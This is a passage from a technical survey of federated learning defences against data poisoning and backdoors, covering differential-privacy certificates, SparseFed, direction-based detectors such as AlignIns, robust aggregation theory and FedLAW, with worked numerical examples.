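A cap on each client's influence does not by itself guarantee that a prediction stays the same. CRFL obtained such a guarantee by adding noise to the global model, but its proof needs a convex loss and a Lipschitz constant in the data. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, derive one without either, from *differential privacy*. A randomised training procedure has this property if changing one participant's data hardly changes the probabilities of the models it can produce. Formally, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client's data, and any set $E$ of possible models,

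$$\Pr[\text{model from } D \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{model from } D' \in E] + \omega .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the loss of privacy instead of the distortion budget, and $\omega$ is a small probability, which privacy papers write as $\delta$.

To provide differential privacy, the server clips each of the round's $m$ uploads to length at most $C$ and adds them up. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum and divides by $m$. Each round uses some of the privacy budget, and an accounting method calculates the total for the whole run.

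Let $F_1$ be the model's average confidence in its leading class over the randomness of training, and $F_2$ its average confidence in the runner-up. By the definition, one malicious client can lower the first to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}(F_1 - \omega)$ and raise the second to at most $e^{\varepsilon}F_2 + \omega$. The leading class therefore stays ahead if

$$F_1 > e^{2\varepsilon}F_2 + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\omega .$$

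For $k$ malicious clients the privacy loss rises to $k\varepsilon$. If $\omega$ is negligible, the prediction is safe as long as

$$k < \frac{\ln(F_1/F_2)}{2\varepsilon} .$$

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.1, the certificate tolerates four malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, one at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and none at $\varepsilon = 1$.

The server does the clipping and adds the noise itself, so the certificate covers false labels, forged updates and scaling as well as distorted inputs. However, the certificate applies to an average over many training runs with fresh noise. A server would have to repeat the training to estimate that average, and the prediction of any single trained model could still change.

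The noise also makes the method unsuitable for small federations. For the sketch classifier's 12,810 parameters and $\sigma = 1$, the noise in the average is about $113\,C/m$ long, while the average of the clipped uploads can be no longer than $C$. The noise is $11.3\,C$ with ten clients per round and $0.11\,C$ with 1,000.

In experiments on images and tweets, Xie, Li and colleagues found that predictions could be certified against more malicious clients under moderate privacy than under very strong privacy, because heavy noise narrows the gap between the model's confidence in its top two classes. The certificate also tolerated fewer malicious clients when clients were more heterogeneous, because the models were less accurate.

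They also prove a lower bound on the loss the attacker tries to minimize, such as the model's loss on images that carry a backdoor pattern and the attacker's label. When $\omega$ is negligible, $k$ malicious clients cannot reduce this loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without the attack. With three malicious clients and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, at least about 55 per cent of the loss remains. Stronger privacy, meaning a smaller $\varepsilon$, brings the factor closer to 1.

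Xie, Li and colleagues also analyse a scheme in which each client clips its per-example gradients and adds noise at every local step. The certificate then holds up to a certain number of altered examples rather than malicious clients. The scheme suits honest clients whose data an outsider may have altered, since a client with modified software can skip the clipping and the noise.

Noise that clients add makes detection harder. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* that it obscures the true updates. In the bell-curve example, a server catches 91 per cent of clients with a deviation of $3s$. If every client adds independent noise with standard deviation $3s$ along that direction, the total spread rises to $3.16s$ and the server catches only 24 per cent of them. Noise that the server adds after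 summing the uploads does not make detection harder, because the server can inspect the uploads first.

### How far the final model can move

*SparseFed* uses clipping to bound the distance between the final models trained with and without an attack. It calls this bound the *certified radius*, whereas CRFL used the term for the largest pattern that could not change a prediction.

If a share $p$ of the devices is malicious and the server clips at $C$, these devices add a vector of length at most $pC$ to the average in each round. (Compared with what the same devices would have sent honestly, the change can be twice as large.) Later rounds can amplify the difference, and the certified radius is

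$$R = \Lambda\,(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\,pC .$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and $c$ limits how fast any one coordinate of the gradient can change as the parameters move.

The formula gives very large values. *SparseFed* derives $c = 1/4$ for a single softmax layer. With 12,810 parameters, $\Lambda = 1$ and 1 per cent of devices malicious, $R$ is about $32\,C$. But with plain averaging of clipped uploads, each model stays within $C$ of the starting point, so the two are at most $2C$ apart. *SparseFed* states that the radius may not be tight and uses it to motivate a change in the averaging rule.

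Under this rule, the server applies only the $k$ largest coordinates of the averaged update and keeps the rest for later rounds. In the formula, $2k$ replaces $d$, plus a term for the part the server holds back. For $k = 100$, the growth factor falls from about 3,200 to 51. The reasoning is that malicious devices need to change coordinates that most honest devices leave alone, and those coordinates seldom rank among the largest.

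On FEMNIST, with 35,000 simulated devices that each took part once, the method reduced the success of forged updates by more than 97 per cent and lowered test accuracy by at most 1 per cent. A small, steady deviation could still get through in principle, because if a coordinate receives the same push in every round, the amount held back grows until the server applies it. Honest clients with rare data depend on the same mechanism to influence the model.

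### Measured sizes and directions

Researchers hoped to build a general detector partly because they expected poisoned gradients to be larger than clean ones and to point in a different direction. In 2020, Hong and colleagues measured both properties in ordinary centralised training. When they blended coats into pictures labelled "dress", the average gradient on the altered pictures pointed partly against the clean one. In the retrained network, the two gradients became nearly opposite as the coat replaced the dress.

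Hong and colleagues trained a backdoor into a network by putting a white square in 1 per cent of the training images, labelling them "coat" and retraining the network for 20 passes. At first the altered images had much longer gradients than the clean ones. By the end, the network had learned the pattern, so the altered images' gradients were far shorter than the clean ones and nearly perpendicular to them. A test for long or opposing gradients would have missed the backdoor by then. Detection is even harder for a federated server, because it receives only a client's average of altered and clean gradients.

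Hong and colleagues then tried to suppress these differences with per-example clipping and noise. The results depended heavily on the attack:

- Random false labels, amounting to 40 per cent of the number of clean examples, cost a model 2.8 per cent of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1 per cent with it.
- Against a stronger attack with the same share of poisoned data, clipping did not help. At one threshold it increased the loss from 17.8 to 21.7 per cent.
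- A single poisoned shopping record made the model misclassify a chosen target in 47 per cent of attempts without clipping and 9 per cent with it.
- When the attacker could add several records, it succeeded in about 95 per cent of attempts or more at every clipping threshold, though the average number of records it needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4.
- Adding noise reduced the success of that last attack to 7 per cent, but cost the model three-quarters of its accuracy.

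The difference between altering one record and altering several matches the bound $2\kappa q/n$ for clipped gradients. Clipping limits how much each altered example contributes, but contributions in the same direction still add up.

### Direction tests under uneven data

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) proposes a detector called AlignIns, which ignores the length of updates at first. It calculates the cosine of the angle between each update and the current global model. It also finds the majority sign of each coordinate across all clients, and counts how many of the largest 30 per cent of each update's entries have the majority sign. The server discards any client that lies more than one standard deviation from the median on either score, then clips the remaining updates to their median length.

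A radius of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a bell curve and the two scores were independent, the server would discard 53 per cent of clients even when all of them were honest.

Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Two of the three main attacks changed only the clients' data. When all clients had similar data, the backdoor succeeded on 1.9 to 2.7 per cent of test images, compared with 45 to 79 per cent under plain averaging. When the classes were unevenly divided, it succeeded on 1.1 to 2.7 per cent, compared with 42 to 86 per cent. AlignIns also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and the loss grew as the clients' data became less similar. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

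Removing parts of the method shows that the two direction tests are much weaker when clients' data differ. When clients had similar data, either test alone kept the success rate of a data-only backdoor below 4 per cent. When their data differed, the backdoor succeeded on 94 per cent of images with the sign test alone, 78 per cent with the cosine test alone and 47 per cent with both. Adding the final clipping step reduced this to 1.7 per cent, which suggests that many of the malicious updates that passed the tests were longer than typical honest ones.

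The same backdoor's success also depended on the filter's threshold. At a radius of two standard deviations, it succeeded on 57 per cent of images. At half a standard deviation, it almost never succeeded, but the model labelled fewer of the patterned images correctly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the filter discarding honest clients' updates. Their theoretical limit on the error of the filtered average also grows as clients become more heterogeneous.

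Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection when they later retested AlignIns and six other defences in *FedSurrogate*. They used CIFAR-10, again with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and the same degree of class imbalance. The table includes four of these defences and their own method, FedSurrogate. FLShield tests updates on data held by trusted participants. FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. Snowball combines clustering with an anomaly detector, but they ran it without its warm-up stage. Every malicious client used the same full pattern.

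| Defence | Malicious clients flagged (%) | Honest clients flagged (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 99.8 |
| FLShield | 12.5 | 9.3 | 90.1 | 99.7 |
| AlignIns | 33.5 | 40.3 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| FLAME | 99.8 | 31.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |
| Snowball | 100 | 87.6 | 69.9 | 5.0 |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8 | 9.1 | 87.9 | 1.6 |

AlignIns flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones, so the malicious share among the remaining clients rose from 20 to about 22 per cent. FLAME stopped the backdoor but excluded about five of the 16 honest clients, and Snowball excluded 14.

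The two evaluations of AlignIns used different networks and patterns. In the later one, malicious clients also trained for five passes per round and honest clients for two, so the attack involved more than altered data. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-100, AlignIns did far better in the same comparison, flagging at least 96 per cent of malicious clients and between 6 and 29 per cent of honest ones. Abacha and colleagues suggest that the honest updates varied so much there that the closely matching malicious ones stood out.

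FedSurrogate limits the harm from false alarms in two ways. It scores each client across rounds and reinstates those that look suspicious only occasionally. For clients it still flags as malicious, it replaces only the layers where clients' updates differ most and keeps the rest of the update at a reduced weight. Its own designers reported its low error rates, and they chose its main threshold on CIFAR-10 with the same poisoned fraction.

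Another approach is to reduce the variation among honest clients' updates. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the clients' training loss that pulls each local model's internal features towards those of the global model. The server then looks for updates that still stand out. The paper's analysis assumes that malicious clients break the training rules. A client that only alters its data would apply the extra term as instructed, so its update might also move closer to the others.

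### Comparing uploads with trusted data

A server with a small clean dataset can compute a reference update. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) tests defences of this kind on models that detect network intrusions. FLTrust compares the direction of each client's update with the server's reference, while the paper's own method, RepGuard, compares the models' internal features and outputs on the clean data. In the standard setting, up to two of the ten clients were malicious. These clients added a fixed amount to several input features and labelled the result as harmless traffic, and they also forged updates by flipping signs.

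The backdoor succeeded much more often when the distortion was larger. At a size of 0.5, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time without a defence, 23 per cent with FLTrust and 10 per cent with RepGuard. At sizes of 2 and above, it almost always succeeded, with or without a defence.

Larger distortions permit larger gradient deviations, which should be easier to notice, but a larger pattern is also easier for a model to learn. In a linear model with weights $w$, adding a pattern $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. To raise the score on patterned inputs by $r$, training must change the weights by at least $r/\|\delta\|$, so doubling the pattern's size halves the minimum change that the backdoor requires.

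In these tests, a backdoor with a pattern of size 1 unexpectedly succeeded against RepGuard 48 per cent of the time when the clients' data were most uneven and 94 per cent when they were nearly alike. The results varied widely between the six repetitions, and the trend was not steady. Tusar and Sazid attribute RepGuard's advantage over FLTrust on uneven data partly to its use of the server's reference update, which matters more when honest updates differ.

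They also tested a version of RepGuard with access to the attacker's pattern, so that it could check whether each client's model responded to it. This lowered the backdoor's success rate from 49 to 12 per cent. They argue that much of the success earlier papers reported for such defences depended on access to the pattern, which a real server would not have.

Privacy noise during the clients' training did not stop the backdoor either. The backdoor still succeeded 73 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.32$, down from 90 per cent at $\varepsilon = 16.5$. This is consistent with the certificates, because $\varepsilon$ here bounds the effect of changing one training example. For 100 altered examples the privacy loss is 32, and the resulting factor of $e^{32}$ is too large to give any guarantee.

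## Whether robust averaging helps against clients that only alter their data

A server can also use *robust averaging*, which replaces the plain mean of the uploads with a rule that limits the influence of a few outliers. Researchers designed most of these rules for Byzantine clients, which can upload anything. The rules can do worse than the plain mean against clients that only alter their data.

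Let $n$ now be the number of clients, instead of the number of examples one client holds, and let $f$ of the clients be malicious. All clients have equal weight.

### Three rules applied to five clients

Suppose four honest clients upload 1, 2, 3 and 6 for one parameter, so the honest mean is 3. A fifth client is malicious, and the server allows for $f = 1$.

The *trimmed mean* drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The *median* takes the middle value of each parameter. *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each client's upload to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, here two, and selects the one whole upload with the smallest sum.

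| Fifth client's upload | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.4 | 3.67 | 3 | 2 |
| −1 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The robust rules work well against an upload of 100, but a client that only alters its data may be unable to produce one that large. If the most extreme upload it can produce is −1, the plain mean comes closest to 3. The trimmed mean discards the −1, but it also discards the honest 6, which lowers the average more than removing the −1 raises it.

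Discarding honest values is most harmful when clients' data differ. Suppose a model has five parameters, and each of five honest clients has a gradient of 1 for a different parameter and 0 for the rest. This could happen if each client's drawings used a pixel that no other client's did. The mean gradient is 0.2 for every parameter, but the trimmed mean and the median are 0, so training stops even without an attack. Krum selects one client's gradient and discards the other four.

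### The robustness condition

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a condition that covers all three robust rules. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ uploads with mean $\bar g_S$,

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \le \kappa\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2 .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the rule's *robustness coefficient*, not a clipping threshold. The inequality must hold for every group of $n-f$ clients because the server cannot identify the honest group. For the honest group, it limits the squared error to $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest gradients. In the five-client example that variance is 3.5, so Krum's squared error of 1 is 0.29 times the variance. The plain mean does not satisfy the condition for any $\kappa$, since a single client can move it arbitrarily far.

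No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose one of five clients is malicious, and four clients upload 0 while the other uploads 1. If the client that uploaded 1 is malicious, the honest variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But if the malicious client is one of the four that uploaded 0, the honest mean is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875. The squared error of 0.0625 is then a third of the variance, and $f/(n-2f)$ is also a third when $n=5$ and $f=1$.

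The trimmed mean's coefficient is of the same order as this minimum unless $f$ is close to $n/2$. Allouah and colleagues prove coefficients for Krum and the median that stay of order 1 even when very few clients are malicious.

The condition leads to a guarantee for training. Let $F_H$ be the honest clients' average loss, with smoothness constant $\beta$ and minimum $F_H^*$, and let their heterogeneity never exceed $\zeta^2$. With a learning rate of $1/\beta$, gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule finds within $T$ steps a model $\hat\theta$ with

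$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa\zeta^2 + \frac{4\beta\,\big(F_H(\theta_0)-F_H^*\big)}{T}.$$

More training removes only the last term. The other term quadruples if the differences between the honest gradients double, and it would be zero if all honest clients had the same data. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in a broad family of rules whose error depends on the largest deviation among honest uploads.

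### Mixing uploads before combining them

To improve the weaker rules, Allouah and colleagues first replace each upload with the average of its $n-f$ nearest uploads, including itself. This *nearest-neighbour mixing* changes the coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most $8f(\kappa+1)/(n-f)$, which is small when few clients are malicious.

When the fifth client uploads 100, mixing turns all four honest uploads into 3, and every robust rule then returns exactly 3. When it uploads −1, mixing turns −1, 1 and 2 into 1.25 and turns 3 and 6 into 3. This lowers the median from 2 to 1.25, moving it further from the honest mean of 3. Mixing can therefore improve a rule's worst-case coefficient but worsen its result against a plausible upload.

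Allouah and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven classes. One of their five attacks only flipped labels. They also tested the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the uploads. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Rule | Flipped labels | Flipped labels, with mixing | Worst of five attacks | Worst of five, with mixing |
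|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 12.8 | 93.1 | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Median | 33.3 | 93.4 | 19.5 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.9 | 94.8 | 27.5 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 93.9 | 94.2 | 57.9 | 75.3 |

Plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent without an attack. Allouah and colleagues did not test it under attack, so the table cannot show whether the unmixed rules handled flipped labels better than plain averaging would have. Some of the damage may come from the rules themselves, which can discard honest clients with rare digits. The trimmed mean's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points over five repetitions.

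False labels are not always so harmful to a robust averaging rule. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that RFA, which approximates the geometric median, reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on MNIST under flipped labels but only 9.2 per cent under the most damaging forged updates.

### Optimal when the data can be anything

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, a purely theoretical paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that a client that only alters its data does not call for a weaker or less computationally demanding defence than a Byzantine client, which can upload anything. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order against arbitrarily altered data than the trimmed mean guarantees against arbitrary uploads.

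The proof compares two situations that the server cannot distinguish. Suppose five clients use the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ to estimate a mean, and four of them hold the number 0 while the fifth holds 2. The correct answer is 0 if the client with the 2 is malicious, but 0.5, the mean of 0, 0, 0 and 2, if one of the clients with a 0 is malicious. Every client follows the protocol in both situations, so the server receives the same uploads and cannot tell which answer is correct. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 either way, and further rounds provide no new information.

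In general, the honest loss exceeds its minimum by at least order

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

The constant $\mu$ comes from the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, $\|\nabla F_H(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(F_H(\theta)-F_H^*)$, which implies that the gradient is zero only where the loss is at its minimum. Strongly convex losses and some non-convex ones satisfy it.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the matching upper bound for malicious clients that can upload anything. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, and the server combines all uploads with a trimmed mean. After enough rounds, the remaining error is of the same order as the lower bound. When mini-batch noise dominates, however, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to $1+f$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients, so ten malicious clients multiply it by eleven.

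The two bounds match in order but differ greatly in size. In the five-client example, the unavoidable excess loss is 0.031, while the trimmed mean is only guaranteed to keep the excess loss to at most 9. Given this gap, another rule could easily do better against a particular kind of altered data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also cover honest clients whose data an outsider has partly altered. If every client has $b$ corrupted examples out of $m$, and $f$ clients are corrupted completely, the unavoidable error is of order

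$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of per-example gradients within a client. An algorithm achieves this order if each honest client takes a trimmed mean of its own per-example gradients and the server then takes a trimmed mean of the results. When clients differ more from one another than the examples within a client do, a given share of corrupted data is more harmful if it is concentrated in a few clients.

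### When the plain mean is better

The malicious clients' effect on a plain mean has a simple formula. If $M$ is the set of malicious clients and $\bar g_H$ the honest mean,

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n g_k - \bar g_H = \frac1n\sum_{k\in M}(g_k-\bar g_H).$$

If no malicious gradient is further than $A$ from the honest mean, the shift is therefore at most $(f/n)A$. Peng and colleagues use this bound in their 2024 paper on label poisoning. They prove that for smooth losses, convex or not, the squared gradient norm of the honest loss, averaged over training, settles at order $(f/n)^2A^2$.

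For robust rules, they measure heterogeneity by $\xi$, the largest distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean. A rule whose error is at most $c\,\xi$ leaves a squared gradient of order $c^2\xi^2$, with the same constants as for the plain mean. If fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, $c$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$. Even against a rule with the smallest possible $c$, the plain mean has the better guarantee when

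$$A < \frac{n}{n-2f}\,\xi .$$

In the example with honest uploads 1, 2, 3 and 6, $\xi = 3$, so the limit on $A$ is 5. If the malicious client uploads −1, which is 4 away from the honest mean of 3, the plain mean is closer to the honest mean than the trimmed mean is. If it uploads −2, both means are 2, and for anything lower the trimmed mean is closer.

In softmax regression, $A$ is bounded whatever the labels, but it also has to be small compared with $\xi$, which requires heterogeneous clients. If each honest client holds only one class, the honest gradients differ from one another about as much as they differ from a mislabelled client's gradient. Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is then at most of order $\xi$ if all clients' inputs have similar lengths. If honest clients have nearly identical data, $\xi$ is close to zero but $A$ is not, so a robust rule is better.

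They also prove that no algorithm that treats all clients alike can guarantee a squared gradient below order $(f/n)^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. The plain mean is therefore order-optimal when $A$ is of order $\xi$, however many clients are malicious. The trimmed mean's error has an additional factor of $1/(1-2f/n)^2$, which is 1.6 when 10% of clients are malicious and 25 when 40% are.

In the experiments, one of ten clients flipped its labels, either by changing each digit $b$ to $9-b$ or by choosing the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The experiments compared defences including the trimmed mean; FABA, which removes the uploads furthest from the average; centred clipping, which limits each upload's distance from a reference point; and LFighter, which clusters gradients to find flipped labels.

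- **Similar data.** Softmax regression on MNIST was clearly less accurate with the plain mean than with the robust rules.
- **Moderately uneven data.** FABA and LFighter did best in softmax regression. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network did best with these two rules and the plain mean.
- **One class per client.** The plain mean did best on both datasets, in softmax regression and in neural networks, and the measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ were close to each other.

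When each client held one class, all the rules did worse than training without an attack. Even a perfect filter would have done worse, because removing the malicious client also removes the only examples of its digit. A rule that excludes an honest client also loses a whole class, so this split of the data strongly favours the plain mean.

In a follow-up, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) study clients that exchange models directly with their neighbours, without a server. The performance of a robust rule then depends on the largest share of malicious neighbours that any honest client has, while that of a suitable weighted mean depends on the malicious share of the whole network. In one of their networks, these shares were a third and a tenth. On this network, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule when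 each client held its own ten classes of CIFAR-100, but robust rules did better when the clients had similar data.

### How both results can hold

Farhadkhani and colleagues place no limit on the altered data, so a client estimating a mean could replace its number with a million and greatly shift the plain mean. The trimmed mean's error stays bounded whatever number the client chooses. Peng and colleagues assume a finite $A$, which rules out extreme gradients. The plain mean's error is then bounded too, and if $A$ is of order $\xi$, the bound matches the best possible order.

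The two papers also measure heterogeneity differently, with $\zeta^2$ as an average over honest clients and $\xi$ as a maximum. The error of order $(f/n)\zeta^2$ is therefore not necessarily larger than the one of order $(f/n)^2\xi^2$. When $f$ of the honest clients are far from all the others, as in the proof of the lower bound, $\xi^2$ is about $n/f$ times $\zeta^2$, and the two expressions have the same order.

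The two results also assume different classes of losses. Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the excess loss and need the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which softmax regression can fail without weight decay. Peng and colleagues bound the squared gradient and need only smoothness. When the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds, dividing Peng and colleagues' bound by $2\mu$ bounds the excess loss, so the different loss classes don't make the results contradict each other.

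The example with 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2 satisfies both papers' assumptions. The plain mean returns 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 if the correct answer is 0 and by 0.1 if it is 0.5. The trimmed mean returns 0, which is correct in the first case and wrong by 0.5 in the second. The plain mean therefore has the smaller worst-case error on the data used to prove how much error is unavoidable. It loses this advantage only when the malicious client can hold a number well above 2.

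### Small distortions with true labels

Neither paper analyses clients that slightly distort their inputs but keep the correct labels. The argument for the plain mean appears to extend to them, but this is an inference from the earlier bounds, not a published theorem.

Suppose a malicious client's gradient on its clean data would be within $\xi$ of the honest mean, as an honest client's is. If its gradient deviation is at most $B_{\max}$, then

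$$A \le \xi + B_{\max}.$$

The plain mean then has a better guarantee than the best possible robust rule if

$$B_{\max} < \frac{2f}{n-2f}\,\xi .$$

With one malicious client in ten, $B_{\max}$ must be below a quarter of $\xi$. In softmax regression with images of length 1 and weights of norm at most 3, distorting every image by 0.05 gives $B_{\max} = 0.15$, so $\xi$ must exceed 0.58. If each client holds a single class, $\xi$ is about 0.9 for an untrained model with all weights at zero.

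The case for the plain mean is stronger if the server also wants to learn from the malicious clients' clean data. The plain mean is within $(f/n)B_{\max}$, or 0.015 here, of the mean of all $n$ clean gradients, however much the clients differ. A robust rule can be far from that mean even without any distortion, as happened with the five clients with different pixels.

This reasoning needs a useful limit on $B_{\max}$. Peng and colleagues note that their assumptions fail under general data poisoning, where a client can alter its data arbitrarily. For a ReLU network, clipping per-example gradients could provide the limit.

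If the distortion is a backdoor pattern, the attack can also succeed while the overall error stays small. Farhadkhani and colleagues consider only attacks on overall performance and leave targeted attacks open. If the pattern uses a pixel that is black in every honest image, a trimmed mean or median returns a gradient of exactly zero for that pixel's first-layer weights, while the plain mean lets through a share $f/n$ of the malicious gradient. The trimmed mean and median would also erase an honest client's contribution if it were the only one whose images used that pixel. In deeper layers, the pattern affects weights that ordinary images also use, so these rules separate malicious from honest contributions less cleanly.

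### Sensitivity to one honest example

Robust rules can also worsen performance on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies *uniform stability*, the largest change in the expected loss on any test example when one honest training example changes. A stable algorithm has similar average losses on training data and new data.

They analyse a rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ gradients with the smallest variance in their most variable direction. For convex, smooth losses with gradients no longer than $G$, a learning rate of $\eta$ and $m$ examples per client, the change in loss after $T$ steps under data poisoning is at most

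$$2\eta G^2T\Big(\frac{f}{n-f}+\frac{1}{(n-f)m}\Big).$$

They also construct data that produce a change of this order. With $f$ malicious clients and $m$ examples per client, the term due to malicious clients is $fm$ times the other term, so a single malicious client makes the bound about 1,000 times larger when each client has 1,000 examples.

The instability arises because one example can change which clients the rule selects. Suppose three clients have gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and $f = 1$. For single numbers, SMEA averages the closest pair, here 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. If the first client has 50 examples and one of their gradients changes from 0 to −1, its average gradient becomes −0.02. The closest pair is now −0.02 and −1, and SMEA returns −0.51. The plain mean moves only from −0.003 to −0.01.

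Under plain averaging, the convex argument of Hardt and colleagues still applies when some clients alter their data, because each client still uploads the gradient of a fixed convex loss. The stability bound is then $2\eta G^2T/(nm)$, with no additional term for malicious clients. The plain mean is therefore more stable than SMEA under data poisoning, but the model it produces may still be badly poisoned.

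Byzantine clients can do more harm. When at least a third of the clients are Byzantine, Boudou and colleagues prove that $f/(n-f)$ becomes at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

With 15 clients, this expression is 1 for $f=5$ and 2.65 for $f=7$, compared with 0.5 and 0.875 for data poisoning. In the constructed attack, Byzantine clients watch the other uploads and change their own when they notice that an honest example has changed. They can also choose values just close enough to the honest ones for SMEA to include them. A data-poisoning client in this analysis must choose its dataset before training and upload only gradients computed on that dataset. The proof therefore does not cover a client that chooses new data every round.

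Boudou and colleagues simulated the constructed examples for five training steps with 15 clients, one to seven of them malicious. Under data poisoning, the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data closely matched the theoretical bound. Their Byzantine attack produced a much larger gap, even with fewer than five malicious clients. They have not proved whether, with fewer than five, the difference between the two attacks is a constant factor or grows with the number of clients.

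These results are compatible with those of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who study how accurately a robust averaging rule estimates the direction that lowers the honest clients' training loss. In the worst case, altered data can distort that estimate about as badly as forged uploads. Stability depends instead on how two training runs diverge, and altered data still produce gradients of a smooth loss, which helps limit that divergence.

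### Learning the weights

Rules that exclude some clients and weight the rest equally can leave some classes underrepresented. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead adjust the weights during training. Their method, FedLAW, looks for a model $\theta$ and client weights $w_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_kF_k(\theta), \qquad \sum_k w_k=1,\quad 0\le w_k\le t,$$

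where $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss and at most $s$ of the weights may be nonzero. The cap $t$ prevents the server from relying on one client. With $s=n-f$ and $t=1/(n-f)$, the method has to select $n-f$ clients and weight them equally, but a larger cap allows unequal weights.

Each round requires two exchanges. The server collects gradients, takes a trial step with the current client weights and sends out the trial model. The clients return their losses and gradients on that model. The server then raises the weights of clients whose original gradients align with the weighted average of the new ones, and lowers the weights of clients with high losses. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to satisfy the constraints and takes the actual step.

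A client with false labels will often report a high loss on a model that fits the other clients' data, so the method can exclude it if it follows the protocol and reports its loss truthfully. The method could also exclude an honest client with rare data, which may report a high loss for the same reason.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, its accuracy fell to 70.5 per cent when 40 per cent of clients flipped labels. The best competing defence, Bulyan, which combines Krum-style selection with a median, reached 62.2 per cent. FedLAW's lead was smaller, at 59.4 to 56.2 per cent, when clients forged gradients pointing in the wrong direction and the data was more uneven. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds.

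FedLAW's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It assumes that no malicious upload is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can approximate by clipping. The error bound includes the root-mean-square spread of the honest clients' expected gradients, multiplied by $2f/\sqrt{n-f}$. With $f=80$ malicious clients out of $n=200$, this multiplier is 14.6. Under the same assumption, the plain mean's error is at most $2f/n$, or 0.8, times the length of the longest honest gradient. FedLAW's bound can therefore be smaller only if the spread is less than about a twentieth of that length, so it does not explain why the method did well on uneven data.

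## How much damage altered data does in experiments

Many poisoning experiments before 2021 gave the attacker a fifth to a half of the clients, in a federation of 50 to 100 that all took part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control even a quarter of the clients. In 2021 they repeated the attacks under conditions closer to those of a deployed system. They considered only *untargeted* attacks, which try to lower the model's overall accuracy.

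### The production-scale comparison

The researchers' largest simulation divided the handwritten characters of FEMNIST among 34,000 clients and selected 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. The other two simulations used 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, with 25 clients per round. The researchers judged that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1 per cent of clients, and forge updates from at most 0.01 per cent, because forging updates requires breaking into each device and keeping access to it.

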